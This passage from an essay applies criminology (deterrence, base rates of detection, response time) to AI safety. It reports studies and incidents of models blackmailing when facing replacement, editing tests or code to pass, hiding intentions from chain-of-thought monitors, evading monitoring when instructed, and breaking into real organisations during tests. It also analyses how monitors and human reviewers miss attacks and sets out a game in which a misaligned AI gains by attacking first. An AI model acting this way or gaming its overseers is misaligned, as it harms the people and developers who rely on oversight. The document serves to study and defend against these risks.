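Warning the customers may be better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. We would expect this of people who had plenty to lose but hadn't believed in the threat. Crackdowns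 can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks, probably in revenge.

Warnings have less effect on people who have already broken into a computer. Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to attack and had some display a warning once an intruder was inside. Their two experiments recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers and 3,768 on 502. Intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once, and they came back as often as the others, but they stayed for less time. The warning shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection, which are presumably worth more to an intruder.

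Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for cases where an offender keeps offending but does less of it or does it differently. This is useful if the harm grows with the length of the intrusion, but not much use if the intruder needs only a minute to copy a password file.

### Ransomware gangs, governments and mass killers

Ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. They have fortunes to lose, they plan ahead, and police have identified many of their members. In May 2024, American and British authorities named the Russian they believed ran LockBit, then one of the largest groups. But a suspect in Russia has little to fear from a court in New Jersey. An international operation had seized LockBit's sites that February, and the group was back online within a week.

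These groups do respond to threats from police who can reach them. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian or the language of a neighbouring country. The programmers evidently don't want trouble with the police at home. This suggests that better tools for tracing attacks, which looked promising in light of the Danish DNA study, would add little here because the offender's own government won't make the arrest.

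Hackers who work for a government are even safer from prosecution, because they are following its orders. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. Any deterrent therefore has to work on the government, which could lose trade and alliances but knows that its rivals spy too. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies then reported fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline seems to have begun before the agreement, and American officials were complaining again within a few years.

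People seeking mass casualties are the hardest to deter. Those who expect to die in the attack have no reason to fear prison, and others may want the deaths far more than they fear it. A threat may even hasten the attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had property, businesses and thousands of members to lose, but its leaders expected a police raid and apparently attacked to disrupt it. Suppliers and half-committed members may be easier to deter, since they may still want an ordinary life.

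### Models under observation

Experiments on AI systems mostly test whether a model behaves better when it appears to expect detection. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) put 16 models in simulated companies, where some resorted to blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and did not control what it believed, so whatever led it to suspect a test could also have affected its choice.

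In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) controlled what the models were told. They gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by editing the test or writing code that broke the specification. In half of the runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

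Across the five models in the planned experiment, the warning lowered the odds of cheating by 40 percent, but this result was not statistically significant. The effect also varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 97 percent of runs without the warning and 75 percent with it, while models from DeepSeek and Alibaba barely changed. Two Claude models never cheated, so the warning could not lower their rate. Ozer and Nti later added two more models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the warning and 26 with it. These comparisons between models were exploratory, but Kimi's drop is too large to dismiss easily.

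The models' stated reasons for refusing shortcuts did not predict which models an auditor would deter. Ozer and Nti had earlier asked the models to imagine having human impulses, then offered them shortcuts at work. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models often gave fear of getting caught as their main reason for refusing, but the auditor did not change how much they cheated. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons, never mainly fear, but later cheated less when it expected an audit.

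A plain instruction worked better than the auditor. When the researchers told the models that the specification took priority and that they could report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear priorities, so it makes sense to clarify the instructions before adding an auditor.

Threats of punishment can even make behaviour worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest one charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the prompt stated only the rule, ten models always obeyed it and the other two usually did. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including Gemini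 3 Flash, where it fell from 100 percent to 34 percent.

The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of Israeli daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The models that changed their behaviour were weighing costs, as deterrence requires. But the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows that a model can weigh costs on its employer's behalf and is little evidence of whether the model has anything of its own to lose.

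The option to punish may also fail to work on AI agents in settings where it works on people. In a public goods game, players decide how many of their own tokens to put into a shared pot. When players could pay to punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that AI agents' contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size.

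### Deterrence or concealment

An AI system that behaves well when it detects an observer might be deterred only while it is being observed. Drivers similarly slow down for a speed camera and often speed up again once they have passed it, so their speed at the camera is little evidence of how they drive elsewhere. The AI system might instead be behaving well as part of a plan to get its developer to release it.

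The difference hardly matters to a guardian that can watch everything the system does, because the harm doesn't happen either way, but it matters a great deal to a developer using test results to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real. In 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognise 50 and misbehave in about five of them. The developer will see a failure rate of about 0.5 percent, when the rate to expect after release is 10 percent.

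Models carry some of the information they would need for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model would identify the test more than 70 percent of the time. This does not show that the models use the information to decide how to behave.

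Punishing visible misconduct can make it harder to detect. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological analysis of recent AI incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) discuss an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training for writing down bad intentions. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to drug dealers changing how they sell to avoid undercover police, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence, though they note that nobody has shown the same mechanism at work in both. They also mention a result that points the other way, in which Claude Mythos 5 was more candid when researchers told it that nobody was observing it.

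Measuring the harmful act directly is the best way to tell whether an agent has stopped doing it or is only hiding it. Ozer and Nti judged cheating from the finished code, regardless of what the agent reported, so the drops for GPT-5.6 and Kimi were real reductions in cheating. The results don't show what either model would do if it believed auditing had permanently ended.

### Copies, prison and acting first

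Criminologists have begun to ask whether theories about human offenders apply to machines. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that they should study AI agents as social actors, not only as criminals' tools. He separates three kinds of machine behaviour. Deviant behaviour departs from expectations without necessarily breaking a rule, as when two pricing agents collude legally. Unlawful behaviour breaks a regulation or a contract, and criminal behaviour, such as fraud or breaking into a computer, falls under criminal law. These categories let a guardian act on a warning sign before anyone has settled whether a machine can commit a crime.

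Campedelli doubts that theories about humans will apply unchanged to machines, because machines lack guilt and empathy, may imitate each other much faster than people do, and could behave less like humans as developers train them on machine-written text. He also raises the possibility of AI agents policing other AI agents, much as antivirus software already stops malicious programs. But he warns that people could abuse these agents and that suspicious behaviour is hard to define when systems are opaque.

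Deterrence transfers especially badly from human attackers to AI systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid find no sign that fear of a sanction restrained any agent in the incidents they studied, and they point out that developers, business partners and victims bore the costs. An AI system does not lose years of its life or time with its children in prison. Its developer can penalise it during training, but that works by changing the system itself, whereas a threat is meant to change an offender's choice without changing the offender.

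When an AI system runs as many copies, it is unclear whom to punish. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest treating millions of copies as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. Deleting one copy would then barely set back that decision-maker, because the rest could carry on its work. Deleting all of them would be a real penalty, but it would also cut off every customer who relied on the service, so the developer might hesitate to carry out the threat.

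The threat of shutdown is even weaker if an AI system expects to be replaced anyway. Suppose the system values its continued operation at *V* and expects its developer to replace it with probability *r*, however well it behaves. Being shut down for misbehaving would then mean an expected loss of only (1 − *r*)*V*. If *V* is 100 and *r* is 90 percent, that loss is 10. Developers routinely retire old models, so a high *r* is realistic.

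Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humanity and a misaligned AI that is roughly as capable as people. Each side can attack or ignore the other, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell below lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

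If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the AI has a reason to attack first, and adding a legal penalty doesn't change this because the AI already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

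Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the result depends on the payoffs. If fighting would harm the attacker enough, holding back could be the better choice. The model also doesn't cover today's systems, because their developers can still switch them off, and there is little evidence so far that AI models consistently treat shutdown as a loss. In the programming experiment, some runs included a threat of shutdown, which should have given the agents more reason to pass the tests by any means. The three models that cheated in the planned experiment did so in 67 percent of those runs, compared with 68 percent of runs with no pressure.

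### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, though they are not people. An AI might sell a new cancer treatment in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. Each deal would benefit both sides, and war would end the trade, so the more deals they expect to make, the more they gain from peace. The AI would also own property that a court could take away.

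They argue that a right not to be shut down would do much less alone. It benefits the AI only at its owner's expense, so the AI would have good reason to expect humans to revoke it. The AI could more easily believe that trade would last, because humans would want it to continue.

The obvious objection to letting an AI own property is that it could buy weapons, influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not increasing its ability to harm people, and would deny it any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. But the same guardians who were struggling to deter the AI would have to notice when it broke those conditions.

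Trade also restrains a partner only if that partner needs it. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful long after AI surpasses them at every task, because an AI with limited computing power would still gain by leaving some work to humans. They concede that an AI would have no reason to keep trading if it did not need human labour and could defeat humanity with negligible effort and losses. Even in their improved game, mutual attack remains stable because an AI that expects an attack should still attack.

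Another difficulty is that the bargain requires patience. Ozer and Nti asked seven models to choose between smaller immediate payments and larger later ones. Telling a model that it was under pressure made it discount the future 2.8 times as steeply in a new conversation, and 12.6 times as steeply when the same sentence followed its earlier answers. A system whose patience depends this much on the conversation would be an unreliable trading partner. Future systems may have steadier goals, but then people would need to grant the rights before knowing whether those goals made trade worthwhile.

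### Shutdown without deterrence

The threat of shutdown deters an AI system only if the system expects it, would rather avoid it and can avoid it by behaving well. Actually shutting the system down can stop an attack without any of these conditions, but someone has to shut down every copy and disable any programs or stolen passwords that would let the attack continue. The developer can do this while the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but copies running elsewhere have to be found first.

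Cutting off a person who misuses AI works less well. A banned customer can open another account, as booter operators opened new sites, or download a model that no company can withdraw. A ban may still deter people who would lose a business account or damage the reputation attached to their real name. It only delays the others, perhaps by no more than the day or two that a booter needed to return.

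The two uses of shutdown also call for different degrees of secrecy. A deterrent has to be public, but a developer has good reason to switch off an AI system without warning if the system might attack once it learns that it will be replaced.

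## Detecting rare harmful acts among many harmless ones

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can punish, ban or shut down an offender. With ordinary crime, the victim usually notices. Police learn of most crimes from victims or witnesses, and much less often from an officer who happens to see one.

Even so, victims don't report many crimes. Every year the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks about 240,000 people whether anyone has attacked them or stolen from them, and whether they told the police. Their answers suggest that police learned of roughly 45 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes in 2023. A similar survey in England and Wales suggests that victims report fewer than one fraud in seven. Criminologists call the crimes missing from police records "the dark figure of crime".

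Police solve only some of the crimes they hear about. US police count a crime as cleared when they have charged someone, or when they have identified the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died. In 2024 they cleared about six in ten murders but only about one in six property crimes. If victims report 30 percent of property crimes and police clear a sixth of those, about 5 percent end with an identified offender. This figure is rough because the survey and the police records cover different years and somewhat different crimes.

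Closed-circuit television is probably the nearest thing in policing to an automated monitor. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on it and pooled 76 evaluations. Crime fell by 13 percent in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. It fell by 37 percent in car parks, but cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. They worked better when staff actively watched the screens, and better still alongside other measures such as improved lighting.

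Cameras also help police solve crimes, though less often than one might expect. Matthew Ashby studied about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways, which have many cameras. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent.

AI developers can keep a transcript of everything a model does on their own servers. The hard part is finding the few transcripts that show harmful acts.

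### Harms that no victim reports

Some victims of AI misuse find out at once, as when ransomware locks a hospital's staff out of their files. But a thief who copies a database leaves the original in place, so its owner may learn of the theft only when the data turn up for sale.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during testing, and that neither of the two Anthropic managed to contact had detected the intrusion. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional companies in test environments that should have been sealed, but a misconfiguration left some of these environments connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data.

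Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automated defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them was a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malware, and the package got into the company through that scanner.

Other harms may go unreported until it is too late, because nobody has been hurt yet or the victims don't know. Someone planning a biological attack with a model's help has not yet hurt anyone. An AI system that quietly sabotages its developer's research harms people who trust its work and may never check it. Even a victim survey would miss these cases, so a guardian has to find them in the records of what models and users do.

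### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a developer's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or share of sessions that are harmful, is then one in 100,000. The developer's monitor catches 95 percent of harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of only 0.1 percent, meaning it flags one harmless session in every thousand. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

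In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A better detection rate hardly helps here. A monitor that caught every harmful session would raise only five more true alarms and the same 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in 100,000, which is roughly the base rate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, makes a similar point about a monitor that is right 99 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless cases. In the example here, that monitor would raise 99 true alarms and 100,000 false ones.

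If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, 10,095 alarms take about 1,680 hours, which is a full working day for 210 people. These reviewers would spend more than 99 percent of their time on harmless sessions, and would probably start to approve sessions without reading them.

To reduce false alarms, the developer could pass every alarm to a second check, perhaps a larger model that spends longer on each case. Suppose this check also catches 95 percent of harmful sessions, has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and makes errors that are independent of the monitor's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms but only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, and four people could review them all. The second check would also dismiss about five true alarms, which is a small loss unless one of those sessions could have led to mass deaths.

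This works only if the two checks make different errors. Both may, for example, mistake a security engineer's legitimate test of a company's defences for an attack. The table shows what happens if the second check wrongly flags some share of the monitor's false alarms for the same reason the monitor did, and has the usual 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the rest.

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
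|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain. A developer could easily miss this in testing, because the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless sessions. On a random sample of harmless sessions, the second check's false alarm rate would be about 1 percent in every row of the table. To detect the overlap, the developer would have to test the second check on the sessions that the monitor had wrongly flagged.

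A developer who worries more about missed attacks than false alarms can raise an alarm when either of two checks flags a session. If the checks are independent and each catches 95 percent of harmful sessions, together they miss one in 400. If they both miss the same sessions, they still miss one in 20, and the developer has paid for a second check that catches nothing extra.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment showing that human approval can add little as a second check on an AI agent. Claude Code is a programming agent, and its auto mode uses an AI classifier to review risky commands that the user would otherwise be asked to approve. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of the approval requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while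 the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised detection from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. They also got worse with time, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual about the damage, so the experiment probably understates what a careful engineer would catch. The results are still a reason not to rely on a tired reviewer to make up for a weak monitor.

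### How well AI monitors perform

Monitors tend to do better when they can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while working through a task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model during training. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but it had found two ways to skip them. GPT-4o caught 60 percent of this cheating when it received only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95 percent when it also received the chain of thought. The model often stated its plans explicitly, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example.

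This is encouraging for the idea of using weaker, trusted models to guard stronger ones. About 77 percent of the alarms were correct, and some of the others may have flagged different kinds of cheating. But the two tricks had spread to nearly every training task, so harmful cases were common. If only one in 100,000 cases were harmful, a far smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

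Guan and colleagues tested monitoring on many more tasks and models, and judged most models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors again did much better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Detection was high in most tests of misbehaviour, except in a set of tasks with broken tools or missing information, where a model only had to pretend that it had finished the job. That lie takes little planning, so the chain of thought may contain no evidence of it.

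Guan and colleagues score monitoring by multiplying the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. The score does not depend on the base rate, which makes models easier to compare but means the score reveals little about the workload. A monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful sessions scores about 0.95 with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and 0.94 with a rate of 1 percent. In the earlier example, that small difference in score means 100,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic, although they say false alarms have not been a big obstacle when monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents for deception.

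#### Agents that go too far

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for harmless and harmful actions, most of them taken from real work. Auto mode uses a classifier to judge each risky action before the agent carries it out. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, decides whether to block each one, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

On 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But adding it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. The 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The two stages use the same model and receive the same information, apart from a final instruction, so they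 are far from independent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer would also find this hard to judge.

A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent matters little here because no person has to deal with each alarm, though it would overwhelm a team of reviewers. The classifier blocks the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Base rates are therefore less of a problem when a defensive system's response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. They matter far more if an alarm means closing a customer's account or calling the police.

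#### People who misuse models

Developers also screen what users ask for. Anthropic built classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and takes very little compute to run. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole refused 0.05 percent of queries. The system added only 3.5 percent to the compute used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has put probes into Gemini as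 well.

On 10 million queries, a refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 5,000 refusals. Some were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate is lower than 0.05 percent. This is progress on false alarms, and protection improved too. People trying to break the system found serious weaknesses about 40 percent less often than with another two-stage design that needed eight times as much extra computing. But nobody knows how many of the queries were harmful, so the refusal rate cannot be used to work out how many harmful ones got through.

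#### Models that are harder to read

Progress on monitoring may not last as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and began monitoring all of its tool use for outside customers for signs of misalignment, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. Forkast, a news site, reported that detection fell below 11 percent in such tests when the monitor could read only the chain of thought.

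In these tests, OpenAI told the model to hide. Overall, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is probably good news, but fewer flags could also mean that the monitor missed more. A fall in recorded crime is ambiguous in the same way, which is one reason governments pay for victim surveys.

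### What developers find when they look

Developers' reports on misuse show that monitoring catches serious offenders. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, that had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began public reporting in February 2024. But these reports cover only the offenders the companies caught, and 40 networks could be nearly all of those misusing OpenAI's models or a small fraction.

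The review that uncovered Anthropic's three break-ins is more informative because it includes the total number of runs searched. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, or roughly four times the base rate in the earlier example. Anthropic had asked these models to hack and had switched off the usual safeguards, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 141 false alarms on this many runs, which a small team could read in a few days.

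However, nobody had looked for the incidents until July 23, when Anthropic began its review, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found all three by July 24, the earliest dating from April. Outside testers then checked their own records and found more. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions.

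By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers had tens of thousands of incidents to investigate. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described these as cases where a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from test environments, hijacking websites or trying to get around monitors.

If tens of thousands of incidents had occurred and the public knew of dozens, the dark figure was about 99.9 percent, compared with 55 percent for violent crime in the United States. This comparison is unfair to the AI companies because the count includes failed attempts and some incidents from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Mills notes that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the tests. A fairer comparison would include only serious incidents, but nobody has published that number.

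The count also depends on how much testing the companies do. They run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a problem in 2 percent of a million runs would produce 20,000 incidents. If they ran twice as many tests next year, the count would double even if the models behaved the same. Recorded drug offences similarly rise when police search more people.

Criminologists dealt with this by surveying a random sample of the public, which also picks up crimes the police don't know about. Similarly, careful reviewers could read a random sample of AI sessions, including ones that no monitor had flagged. This would work well for common misbehaviour. If 1 percent of sessions contained a lie to the user, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 such sessions. But if only one session in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even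 one harmful case, and far more to estimate how many a monitor misses.

To test monitors for the rarest harms, developers have to plant examples and count how many the monitors catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve auto mode, the miss rate of auto mode's classifier fell from 12 percent to 7 percent across all the attacks, including a set that Apollo had withheld. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The true rate could be lower for that reason, or higher for attacks Apollo didn't think of.

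## Responding before the harm is done

Catching an attack prevents nothing unless someone, or some program, stops it in time. The clock starts at the offender's first detectable step and runs until the damage can't be undone. This interval is the time to harm, and a defence succeeds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Suppose a ransomware gang needs 60 minutes from its first suspicious login to encrypt a hospital's files. The hospital's monitor raises an alarm after 20 minutes, the engineer on call takes 30 minutes to work out what it means, and disconnecting the servers takes 5, so the hospital stops the attack with 5 minutes to spare. If the engineer is asleep and takes 40 minutes instead, the hospital loses its files, even though the monitor worked just as well. A minute saved at any stage helps equally, so the hospital should probably hire a night shift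 before it buys a faster monitor.

The condition is less strict when damage builds up gradually. A thief who copies a thousand patient records a minute does less harm if someone stops the copying after ten minutes rather than an hour. When the harm happens all at once, a late response can't prevent any of it, even if it comes only a minute afterward.

### Fences, doors and guards

People who protect nuclear sites have worked on this problem for decades. They hope to deter intruders but don't count on it. According to training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, deterrence is hard to measure and fails against some adversaries. For critical assets, the slides recommend a system that can defeat an intruder who comes anyway.

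Such a system has to detect the intruder, delay them and respond. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) explain in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* that delay is useful only after detection. If an intruder spends an hour cutting through a wall without sensors, the guards gain no extra time, because they don't know they need to respond. Detection counts only once a person has judged the alarm to be real. By this standard, an AI monitor's alarm does not yet count as a detection if it sits unread among 10,000 false ones.

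*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military building standard, gives an example of how long ordinary barriers can delay an intruder. Climbing a fence takes 8 to 10 seconds, breaking through an outer door or window 1 to 2 minutes, and breaking through a hardened inner door 2 to 4 minutes. The intruder then needs 3 minutes inside to finish the job. Including a run across open ground, the total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. In a separate example from Whitehead and colleagues, a five-person response team arrives after 3 minutes and the local police after 30.

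If both examples describe the same site, and we take the middle of each range, the response team arrives with more than five minutes to spare when a sensor on the fence raises the alarm. If the first alarm comes when the outer door gives way, the intruder still needs 6 minutes, and the team arrives in time. If it comes only after the intruder gets through the inner door, 3 minutes remain, and the team arrives just as the intruder finishes. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm gives the team enough time. The local police would arrive too late wherever the alarm was raised.

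Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this reasoning into a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and the method, developed at Sandia Laboratories, estimates the chance that guards reach an intruder in time. For a single sensor, as the textbook appendix *EASI Model* sets out, this is

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(response in time, given an alarm)

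An alarm after the critical detection point comes too late to help. Suppose the sensors on the fence and the outer door each detect half of all intruders, the one on the inner door detects 90 percent, and a motion sensor inside detects 99 percent. If they work independently, only one intruder in 4,000 gets past all four. The site's manager could truthfully report a detection rate of 99.98 percent, but the guards would arrive in time for only 75 percent of intruders, because the two best sensors are past the critical detection point.

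Many of the detection rates that researchers report for AI monitors come from finished transcripts, so a monitor gets full credit even if it catches an attack only at the last step. Anthropic's auto mode, which checks actions before they are taken, is an exception.

Guards who arrive in time still have to defeat the attackers. In *Physical Protection System Design*, Aragon (2013) treats this as a separate problem and calls success "very difficult to measure".

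### The delay before anyone calls the police

Police usually have no walls to slow an offender, and they start late. In 1975 the Kansas City police, who had already tested routine patrols, began to study what happens between a crime and an officer's arrival. Observers rode in patrol cars, analysts timed recordings of calls, and interviewers asked victims and witnesses what they had done before calling.

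The National Institute of Justice's *Response Time Analysis* (1980) covers 1,308 crimes. For the more serious ones, the median time before someone called the police was 6 minutes 17 seconds. Dispatching a car took 2 minutes 50 seconds, and driving there took 5 minutes 34 seconds. On average, nearly half the delay came before the police knew about the crime. Before calling, people talked to someone else, looked around the scene or chased the suspect. Apathy was the strongest predictor of a long delay.

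In 62 percent of the serious cases, people discovered the crime only after it had happened. Officers made an arrest at the scene in 174 of the 1,308 cases, but usually someone had already caught the suspect or could identify them. Only 46 of the arrests, 3.5 percent of all cases, could be credited to a fast response. If people waited more than five minutes to report a serious crime, how fast the police drove made virtually no difference.

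Burglaries, frauds and forgeries that someone noticed in progress made up only 56 of the crimes but produced 24 of those 46 arrests, probably because a witness could call the police without alerting the offender. Police also caught someone in 7 of the 15 serious crimes that burglar alarms revealed, but they answered another 636 alarm calls and found no crime. An AI guardian has the same reasons to raise its alarms quietly and to keep false ones rare.

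Criminologists took the Kansas City results to mean that police gain little by hurrying. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018), in *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates*, challenged this with records of more than 300,000 crimes in Greater Manchester. Police hurry to some kinds of crime more than others, which would bias a simple comparison of fast and slow responses, so the researchers looked at small patches, about 556 by 332 metres, that straddled a boundary between police divisions. Officers usually set out from their own division's station, so neighbouring streets could be very different distances from the stations that served them.

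In one study, a 10 percent increase in response time lowered the share of crimes that police cleared by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 38 percent. When officers arrived sooner, they made more arrests on the spot, and victims and witnesses were more likely to name a suspect.

An effect this large is hard to believe for crime in general. Taken literally, it means that halving response times would raise the clearance rate from 38 to about 70 percent. A simple comparison of fast and slow responses gives an effect only a tenth as large. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier suggest that distance mostly delays police in the cases where speed matters most, so their estimate may describe those cases better than the average case. They still make a persuasive case that speed helps. The Kansas City study was far smaller, and its analysis of response times counted only arrests at the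 scene. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier also criticize that study for evaluating only driving time, which is unfair to its final synopsis, because the synopsis covers all three stages.

The Manchester study measured response time from the moment someone called the police, so it does not contradict the finding that much of the delay comes before the call. Clearing a crime is also different from preventing it, and many of the Manchester thieves had presumably left before the police arrived. For an AI guardian, the equivalent of the delay before the call can be very long. Anthropic took months to find the earliest of Claude's break-ins.

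### How fast intruders move

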